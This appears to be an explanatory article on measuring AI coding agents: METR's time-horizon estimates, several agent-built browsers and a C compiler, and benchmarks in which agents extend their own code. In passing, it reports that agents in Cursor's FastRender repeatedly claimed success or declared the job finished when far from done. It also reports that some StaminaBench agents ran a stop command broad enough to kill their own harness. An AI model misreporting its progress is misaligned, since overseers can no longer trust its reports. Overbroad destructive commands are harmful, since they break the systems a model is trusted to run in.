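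METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14 and a half hours to eight or to 20. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart's page also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. Those two models led MirrorCode's June results, so nobody could check whether the two approaches gave consistent results for them.

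The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR said in January that it was working on this. MirrorCode already has some. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would accept such work, since they might have to quit their jobs to do it.

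By the same arithmetic, timing people would become too expensive near the top of a ladder. An application that takes a day costs about $400 per attempt, so timing several people is cheap. A program that takes one person a year, or about 2,000 hours, would cost $100,000 per attempt, and a single attempt is a poor measure of how long the task usually takes. For programs that large, the makers of a ladder would have to estimate the time instead, and an error of a factor of four either way is normal for such estimates.

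### How the analysis changes the answer

With so few long tasks, the choice of statistical method matters. Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's March note tests other choices, mostly on Opus 4.6. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The standard curve treats a failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures make the best fit flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

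By the same figures, the actual 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter in the worked example above. METR also tried several other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared methods of fitting the curve by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and checking its predictions against the hidden results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. Even about 230 tasks were too few to make a separate slope for each model worthwhile, so a ladder of that size or smaller may not reliably show whether a particular model fails suddenly or gradually.

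METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changed the horizons of most other models by only 5% to 10%. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

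Errors in the human times can push the horizons either way. When researchers estimate times for many tasks, the tasks ranked longest are disproportionately those they overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points to a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which excludes people who gave up, even though their failure suggests that the task was long. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

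ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more stable, with changes of less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the time between doublings stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that from the public data.

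Doubling the human time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose by almost the same amount with each doubling. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This mostly supports using human time to space a ladder of whole programs, because nearly all of them take people longer than 30 minutes. But Fithian had the same shortage of long tasks as METR, so the even spacing is least certain for long tasks, which matter most to such a ladder.

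### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An appendix covers another modelling method, which METR calls MCI.

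The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026) reports this in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, naming OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and giving a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months. Progress was faster than people who follow the subject closely had expected. In January, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of 2026 was tasks of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In April, Lee wrote that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the pace continued.

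A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 days for models since 2023 in the January analysis and about seven months from 2019 to 2025. These figures do not establish a steady acceleration, because they cover different periods and different tasks, and in January a change of tasks alone had shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the staff finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet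 METR's minimum standard and still be of no practical use to them.

Such results are hard to place on a time scale. A researcher can judge an evaluation design to be good or bad, but there is no pass-or-fail test for it, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The most serious objection to METR's scale is that its main tasks are tidier than much paid work. They are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the results. Lee points out that the goal of a project may change while people work on it, that they often have to deal with others, and that they may not agree afterwards on whether the work was good. These complications probably grow with the length of a job, so a month-long benchmark task may be less realistic than a one-hour task.

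Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the leading models of September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about nine minutes).

The first number in that comparison looks too high. METR didn't measure it; Naam took it from an extrapolation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. If a model has a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week, the slope in the worked example gives it an 80% horizon of about ten hours. That is still 50 times as long as 12 minutes, so a better estimate would shrink Naam's gap but not close it. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on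 the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models, including the two leading ones, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*

METR accepts much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier ones. Its later research found that their performance also drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate jobs. It expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. Naam disputes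 that real work shows similar growth. OpenAI's internal horizon for such work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

A ladder with fixed specifications and hidden tests would have the same bias towards clean tasks. If an agent reached the rung for week-long programs, a customer with a complete specification would have some reason to expect the same result, but one still working out what the program should do would have much less.

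## The case for attempting a browser or compiler directly

Graded suites and human timings both become expensive near the top of a ladder. Some developers skip the easier levels and give agents one enormous, very hard project, usually a browser or a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run), and watch what goes wrong. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini recommends pushing models to their limits and studying where they start to break down. Carlini also wants early warning of future capabilities, since later models will probably do reliably what today's can only just manage.

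A browser suits this purpose unusually well. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's browser, says that the task is extremely ambitious but well specified, and that anyone can see how well the result works. The web standards settle most questions about what the program should do, so agents can work for days without asking. A misplaced button is obvious even to someone who can't read the code. There is also plenty left to build after JavaScript, including WebAssembly, which lets web pages run compiled programs, and WebGPU, which gives pages access to the graphics hardware.

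The other argument is that some problems don't show up in small projects. Agents don't interfere with one another on a job that one of them can finish in an afternoon, and a bad early design does little harm if nobody builds on it. The small games that Rašić has long used to compare models are now easy for the newest ones, so in *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) wanted to see how an autonomous system behaves over time on a large project.

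### Cursor's FastRender

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with a single agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a detailed plan for a browser engine, and Lin kept telling it to continue. The model could write good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan and repeatedly reported success when it was far from finished. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely. The harness could use them to build a simple browser without JavaScript, but one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete engine.

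Lin then ran many agents of equal rank at once and had each record what it was doing in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three. The agents also chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. In a later version, a single agent in charge of everything sometimes stopped work at random or declared the job done.

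In the design that worked, a root planner studies the code and hands out tasks. It can create other planners for separate areas, such as the rules for page styles. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports back, without talking to other workers. This system ran for about a week without human intervention and peaked at about 2,000 agents.

Cursor announced the result on January 14, 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported over a million lines of code in 1,000 files and wrote that new agents could still understand the code and make meaningful progress. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described more than three million lines and a from-scratch engine with its own JavaScript component, according to *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Briefly's extract from a report in The Register.

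Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported checking the last 100 commits and finding none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no build instructions, no reproducible demonstration and no version marked as working. It had never stated that the browser worked, but embedding-shapes thought the announcement implied that it did. They proposed that, to support such claims, a browser should at least compile and display a trivial HTML file.

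Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. On Willison's own blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Willison still found the result very impressive and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine.

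The criticism was right about the code Cursor had published, but the project was closer to working than it looked. Lin later explained that the broken builds came from a deliberate trade-off. When the system required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stop everyone, because workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore allowed small errors, and found that their number stayed low and steady. The code was rarely completely clean, and a release needed a final round of repairs. embedding-shapes had expected the errors to multiply once somebody began fixing them, but they evidently didn't multiply enough to prevent a working build. It is unclear how much of that repair the agents did themselves.

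The phrase "from scratch" also needs qualifying. The agents used an outside library called Taffy for two of the main page layout methods. One agent brought in QuickJS, a ready-made JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing one. When Willison spoke to Lin about the project, the agents had disabled JavaScript altogether while their own engine was unfinished. GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable without it, if a little slow. Lin had never told the agents which libraries they could use, and a later run with explicit rules corrected this.

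Cursor didn't publish the cost. A column extracted in Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* estimated that the week's run used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost millions of dollars at list prices. That estimate may be much too high. A screenshot from Lin's demonstration to Willison shows that one machine running about 120 agents had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. At that rate, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. The earlier run may have used tokens faster, and Lin says only that the whole effort took "trillions of tokens".

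People who know browsers were less impressed than Willison. Oliver Medhurst, who used to work at Mozilla, was impressed that agents could manage so much code, even poorly, but called the result bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine". As Briefly reports, he pointed out that the independent engines Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each.

The most useful evidence about long-term maintenance came after the dispute. The structure of the first simple browser proved unsuitable for a full one, which Lin blames on the original specification. A later run split the program into many self-contained parts. This left the code badly broken at one point, but within days the agents were making progress on repairing it. Lin had changed the instructions by then, however, so the recovery doesn't show that the agents would have noticed the problem by themselves.

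### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini had been testing the whole Claude 4 series on one project, writing a compiler for the C language. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In February 2026, Carlini reported what happened when 16 agents running Opus 4.6 tried to write one that could compile the Linux kernel, the C program at the core of the Linux operating system.

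None of Carlini's agents was in charge. Each had its own copy of the code and locked a task by creating a small text file with the task's name, so that the others would pick something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file, and a simple loop started a new session. Cursor's agents had failed with locks a few months earlier, probably in part because they all had to lock the same file, whereas Carlini's agents locked only the task they were working on.

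After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiles FFmpeg and SQLite and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler isn't a replacement for a real one, though. The programs it produces are less efficient than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Its own tools for the last steps of turning code into a finished program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. On ordinary PC processors, Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' compiler calls GCC for that part because its own output is over 60 kilobytes, and Linux's limit is 32.

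Compiling Linux also exposed a problem that the test suites had not. While the agents were fixing hundreds of separate failing tests, each could take a different one. The kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and giving only the rest to the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files GCC had not compiled, and further rounds could narrow it down. This let the agents look for different bugs in parallel. The method worked well, but a person thought of it, and it depended on having a finished compiler for the same language.

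Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this and tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, with only partial success. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Of the four attempts, this one comes closest to showing an agent system reaching the limit of its abilities.

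Carlini called the quality of the Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near that of an expert. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the Clang compiler for C, called the project a milestone because the AI had kept a whole system of interacting parts coherent (quoted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents lose control of a program's structure as soon as it grows large. Yet the project became hard to change at 100,000 lines, so a sensible overall structure doesn't guarantee that a program stays easy to work on.

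### One agent in three days

In late January, embedding-shapes followed up the criticism of Cursor with a browser of their own, called one-agent-one-browser. They decided in advance that it had to be built in no more than three days, use no outside Rust libraries, run on Linux, Windows and macOS, and display some websites. It could use the image and text functions built into each operating system.

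The browser described in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* has about 20,000 lines of code. In comments reproduced on the site's front page, embedding-shape puts the engine and its Linux support at 14,000 lines and the Windows and macOS support at 6,000. A single agent wrote all of it, using GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Three days' share of a ChatGPT subscription cost about €19. The set-up was also ordinary, with one file of project requirements and another of general instructions that embedding-shape reuses for most projects.

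The web standards were in the project's folder, but as far as embedding-shapes could tell, the agent never opened them. It may have learned enough about browsers in training. If so, being well specified makes a browser easier for an agent to build partly because the internet is full of writing about browsers, and an equally complex program that nobody had written about might be much harder.

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tested the one-agent browser on the same blog he had tried in FastRender. Everything was in the right place except for one missing image, and he found the code pretty readable. He had previously thought a browser would need a large team of agents and millions of lines of code. By his figures, FastRender had about 80 times as much code as the one-agent browser. FastRender also attempted more, including a JavaScript engine, but most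 of the extra code made no visible difference on a simple page.

Another user, on an old Windows 10 system, got worse results. Text appeared in more or less random sizes, colours and positions, and links were blue only some of the time. The user noticed that the browser did much better on Willison's blog and on the home page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers. embedding-shapes replied that it was a really basic browser, made in response to Cursor, and that it lacked the default styles that browsers normally apply. The older version of Windows may also have caused some of the problems. Still, anyone who had seen only the screenshots of Willison's blog would have expected a better browser.

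### Seven weeks of SWB

Rašić's browser, SWB, is the most recent of the four projects and the one where the human had the least technical influence. Rašić began it in early October 2026 by giving Claude a list of websites that had to work, including the BBC, Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, GitHub and Hacker News. Users had to be able to post on Hacker News as well as read it. Claude could use general libraries, for instance to decode images, but it couldn't copy code from other browsers or use a finished engine. It had to write everything specific to browsers itself and record every source it consulted.

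Claude chose Rust and made all the other technical decisions. When it asked for advice anyway, Rašić told it to do whatever it recommended.

The work nearly failed in the first couple of days. Claude was running many agents in parallel, each on a different feature, but the features shared files, so the agents kept editing the same code and Claude spent a lot of time and tokens sorting out the conflicts. Rašić thought the project might collapse and told Claude to work on one feature at a time. Since then, Claude has built, reviewed, integrated and tested each feature before starting the next. It still passes parts of a task to smaller agents. Opus 5.5 does the most complex work, and cheaper models do the rest.

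Better models evidently hadn't solved the coordination problem. But large swarms can succeed on other programs. Willison (2026) describes an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services that a huge swarm of agents wrote in Rust, with 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. An emulator of many separate services is probably easier to divide into independent tasks than a browser. Carlini's agents similarly got stuck when they moved from hundreds of separate tests to compiling one kernel, which was harder to divide.

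By November 20, SWB had about 400,000 lines of browser code and another 500,000 lines of tests. Claude wrote many of the tests by checking how Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, displays something and then making SWB match it. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements were within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić now uses SWB for regular reading, and often opens unfamiliar links in it because it keeps no cookies after it closes.

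SWB still handles complex JavaScript applications poorly. Its engine works, but it only interprets scripts, while the major browsers also compile them into much faster machine code. A bigger obstacle is the huge number of functions a browser must offer to scripts. Claude has added many of the common ones, and Rašić expects the rest to be "a really long slog".

Rašić paid nothing extra because Claude used only spare capacity on a $100-a-month subscription. At the normal price for developers, the work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000. The €19 figure for one-agent-one-browser was also a share of a subscription, so it is probably far below the list price of the computing.

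Rašić has never looked at the code and couldn't review it without knowing Rust, so can report only that development has continued at 400,000 lines without a visible maintenance problem. This is useful evidence, because a program with badly tangled code should eventually become slow to extend or start breaking as it grows. But seven weeks is a short time for a browser project, and someone inspecting the code might find problems that don't yet show when the browser runs.

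### What a single attempt can establish

A single success shows that something is possible, and it can also change forecasts. In early January 2026, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. FastRender made him think he might have been off by three years. After one-agent-one-browser, he raised his 2029 forecast to a browser good enough for general use, built by a small team with AI assistance.

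A success is much weaker evidence of how often agents would succeed. Suppose ten people each try to have agents build a browser, and each attempt independently has a 20% chance of producing something worth showing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only those who succeed write about it, readers will see an impressive browser and none of the failures. Lin was unusually open about what had gone wrong, but the published version of FastRender still came after several failed designs.

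A failure in a single project is also hard to interpret, because the model, the harness, the instructions or the budget could be at fault. When Lin's agents spent their time on obscure features, the cause was a vague instruction to implement the standards, and clearer instructions helped.

Human involvement also varied among these "autonomous" projects. Lin couldn't steer a run once it had started, but rewrote the instructions between runs. Carlini left the code to the agents, but redesigned their tests whenever they got stuck. embedding-shapes directed one agent over three days. Rašić gave no technical advice, but changed how the whole project worked after two days, which may have saved it. Nobody knows how far each project would have got without this help.

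Code size is a poor substitute for easier programs when judging where quality declines. Carlini's compiler became hard to change at 100,000 lines in February, while SWB was still growing smoothly at 400,000 in November. This fourfold difference may not reflect nine months of improvement, because 16 agents wrote the compiler in two weeks, while Claude wrote the browser mostly one feature at a time. Even among browsers, line counts can mean little. FastRender and one-agent-one-browser displayed Willison's blog about equally well despite their different sizes.

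Carlini's project comes closest to a proper measurement. Several models attempted the same compiler, and Carlini could see each one get further than the last. The compiler also had natural stages, from test suites to small programs and finally to Linux. These stages form a small difficulty ladder inside one project, and other large projects could have one too. Such a ladder would still need repeated runs. Carlini also doesn't report whether the earlier models had the same 16-agent harness. If they didn't, some of the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came from the harness.

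### January's browsers and November's

SWB looks like a clear advance on the two browsers from January. It runs JavaScript, which FastRender had switched off. Lin's colleague Jonas Nelle told Goldman in January that he wouldn't delete Chrome for FastRender. Rašić, who owns SWB, hasn't given up a main browser either, but regularly reads websites with SWB.

The conditions were very different, however.

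| | FastRender | one-agent-one-browser | SWB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | January 2026 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Main model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Working time | about a week for the main run | three days | seven weeks |
| Browser code | about 1.6 million lines | 20,000 lines | 400,000 lines, plus tests |
| Human role | rewrote instructions between runs | directed the agent | chose the websites and the pace |
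| Who described the results | its developer and outside users | its developer and outside users | its owner |

Seven weeks is more than twice the roughly three weeks that Cursor's whole research project had taken by late January. An agent with GPT-5.2 might also have got further with that much time, though Lin's early experience with single agents suggests it would have needed a lot of help. The newer model probably explains much of the difference, but the table doesn't show how much came from the model rather than the extra time or Rašić's rule about doing one thing at a time.

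The choice of websites also matters. Claude worked towards a known list of sites, and the two-pixel result comes from one of them. One-agent-one-browser had already shown that a browser can look much better on a few familiar pages than elsewhere. Rašić's habit of opening random links in SWB is somewhat reassuring, but there is no count of how many of those pages worked.

The code for all three browsers is now public, so someone could compare them more fairly by loading the same few hundred pages in each, leaving out any that the developers had used as targets. Ladybird, which people have been developing for years and which now also relies heavily on coding agents, can already be compared with other browsers on the public tests for web standards. According to *Ladybird's first alpha release* (Willison, 2026), it passed 2,184,722 of about 2.25 million tests in October, slightly more than Safari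 and slightly fewer than Firefox. Rašić deliberately ignores those tests, so SWB has no comparable number.

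## The case for making one project grow

Most large programs begin as small ones. Users ask for features that nobody planned for, and each addition has to fit the existing code. A choice that suited the first version can make the tenth addition slow and risky. People who favour testing agents on a growing project think this is how software becomes complex. In their view, a ladder of separate programs misses the decline that matters most, because an agent starts each program with an empty folder and never has to build on its earlier code.

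Rašić's browser grew to 400,000 lines, but Rašić could judge it mainly by using it. A benchmark can test the whole program again after every addition. These tests are becoming more relevant as agents extend more code that agents wrote. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop one feature through several stages, cites a collection of 13,000 real coding sessions. In 37% of them, agents wrote nearly all the code that went into the project.

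### Extending the agent's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, new requirements arrive and the evaluators test the code again. The first version of the benchmark had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints and calculated code quality differently, so its scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

Each problem has three to eight checkpoints and proceeds as follows.

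1. The agent receives the first specification and an empty folder. The specification covers only what a user of the program can observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures.
2. The evaluators run hidden tests on the program's output and measure the quality of its code. They don't tell the agent the results.
3. The agent receives new requirements and the folder as it left it. It no longer has the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before.
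4. The evaluators test the new features and rerun the tests from earlier checkpoints. The cycle then repeats until the last checkpoint.

One of the problems, code_search, has five checkpoints. At the first, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a formula that describes a text pattern, such as any four digits in a row). The second adds support for JavaScript and C++. An agent that built Python into every part of its search code must change all those parts, while one that kept the language-specific code separate has much less to do.

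The third checkpoint introduces patterns with placeholders. A pattern such as print($X) should match any print command, whatever is inside the brackets, and if $X appears twice, both places must contain the same text. The tool must now analyze the structure of the code, so a program designed entirely around regular expressions needs a major rewrite. At the fourth checkpoint, the tool must also select particular kinds of code and repair them automatically. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that never separated the languages has to do more rework. By then, one function in one solution had grown to 117 lines, with a branch for each kind of rule and nearly all the program's decisions.

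Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a correct solution between checkpoints, because the agent would then no longer have to build on its own early choices.

### Passing the new tests and passing all of them

A checkpoint can count as solved in several ways. A strict pass requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated pass requires only the current checkpoint's own tests. A core pass requires only the tests of functions that the specification explicitly mentions or shows. If an agent gets one feature wrong at the second of five checkpoints, never fixes it, and does everything else perfectly, it earns four isolated passes but only one strict pass.

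None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, with strict passes at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), isolated passes at 28.1% and core passes at 66.8%. So its main features usually worked, and it lost most of its credit on error handling and less obvious cases.

Much of the low strict score is not caused by the project growing. GPT-5.5 had no strict pass in 18 of the 36 problems, so in each of those it failed a test at the first checkpoint, when it had no earlier code to build on.

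The core tests, which cover only the newest features, give better evidence of decline. Averaged over the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Both changes could have happened because the agents' own code had become an obstacle, but also because the later features were harder.

### Measuring untidy code

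Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of untidiness. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation starts with cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function without any decisions has a CC of 1, and each "if" adds at least one more. The team combines this with the function's length in lines of code (SLOC) to give each function *f* a mass:

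mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has nine functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each, and one with a CC of 30 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, so together they have 144. The large one has 30 × √100 = 300. Erosion is 300/444, or about 0.68, which is also the average for the agents' programs. If the agent cut the large function into pieces with a CC of 10 or less, erosion would drop to zero even if the pieces were no easier to understand, so a low score doesn't prove that the design is good.

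Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code)

The team wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of the seven command-line options the function had to recognise, although a single shared function would have been enough.

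For comparison, the team measured 473 maintained Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, and erosion averaged 0.34 and 0.68, respectively. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects' histories. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but that ratio is hard to interpret because a step there is a whole set of new requirements, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled versions.

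The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. They were told to satisfy the specification and that "That is all you need to do", whereas people who maintain a project for years have a reason to keep it tidy. And redundancy can be deliberate. The widely used Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, largely because it keeps separate files for each family of AI models even where the files repeat one another.

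One prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, needless checks and other common faults. With it, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict passes also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code quality started higher with the prompt but still generally declined from one checkpoint to the next. A prompt that made agents plan first had a similar effect.

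Tidier code didn't bring more passes, and correlations in an appendix may explain why. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion was slightly better at predicting the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. So erosion may describe something programmers dislike without predicting when an agent will fail, at least within eight checkpoints. The damage could still appear later, or when a person has to take over the code.

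### Results in November 2026

The research company Snorkel AI hosts a leaderboard for *SlopCode Bench*. These are some of the leaderboard's results as of November 21. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
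| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three strict passes, 32 to 29, which is very slow progress in a year when the top score on Vibe Code Bench rose by more than 20 points. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra was on the list yet. Opus 5.5 wrote tidier code at higher effort, but it cost four times as much and had three fewer strict passes, another sign that tidiness and correctness are separate.

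The quality columns should be read with some caution. Astra's verbosity is 0.16, below the human average, yet the same page lists 83% of Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. By the definition above, verbosity can't be lower than that share, so either the two columns use different rules or one is wrong.

### A hundred changes to one server

Eight checkpoints cover only a short part of a program's life. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over as many as 100 rounds of changes. The agent first builds a REST server, a program that stores records and lets other programs read and change them over the web. This is roughly the part of a CRUD application that the user doesn't see. Each later round combines five changes, such as renaming a field, deleting a type of record or adding a report. Ordinary code generates the tests. The run ends when the agent fails a round.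 The servers that lasted longest grew to about 6,000 lines.

The team tried seven open models in six harnesses, with 20 different servers for each combination. Without any feedback on failed tests, the best combination, GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness, passed 6.2 rounds on average. Many of the first failures were small. For example, agents often let users leave fields empty that the instructions said were required.

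An agent could score 6.2 rounds without getting any worse, so this result doesn't by itself show rapid decay. If an agent passes each round with a constant probability *q*, the average number it passes before its first failure is *q*/(1 − *q*). That equals 6.2 when *q* is about 0.86, which means failing about one round in seven.

Detailed feedback helped every model, and the stronger ones gained the most rounds. GLM-5 averaged 57 rounds in the OpenCode harness when it was told which checks had failed and given two more tries at each round, compared with 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed. The stronger models also lasted up to six times as long in their best harness as in their worst. With detailed feedback, GLM-5 lasted only 15.1 rounds in Mini-SWE, although without feedback it had done better there than in OpenCode.

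Some of these runs ended for reasons unrelated to the growing program. A few agents tried to stop their server with a command so broad that it also shut down their own harness. Others caused a fatal error by trying to use a tool while the harness was condensing the conversation. StaminaBench therefore partly measures how reliably a harness runs through a long session. It leaves out the leading closed models because of their cost, and estimates that a full set of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness would cost about $13,600.

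### Harder requests or a worse starting point

The third checkpoint of code_search would be harder than the first even for an agent that had inherited a perfect program. A falling score on a growing project therefore mixes the effect of harder stages with the effect of the agent's own earlier code. To separate them, evaluators can give an agent the same late request twice, once starting from its own code and once from a correct reference program for the previous stage. If the agent does worse at later stages even with the reference program, the requests are harder or the program's size is itself a problem. Any difference between the two scores on the same request comes from the agent's earlier work.

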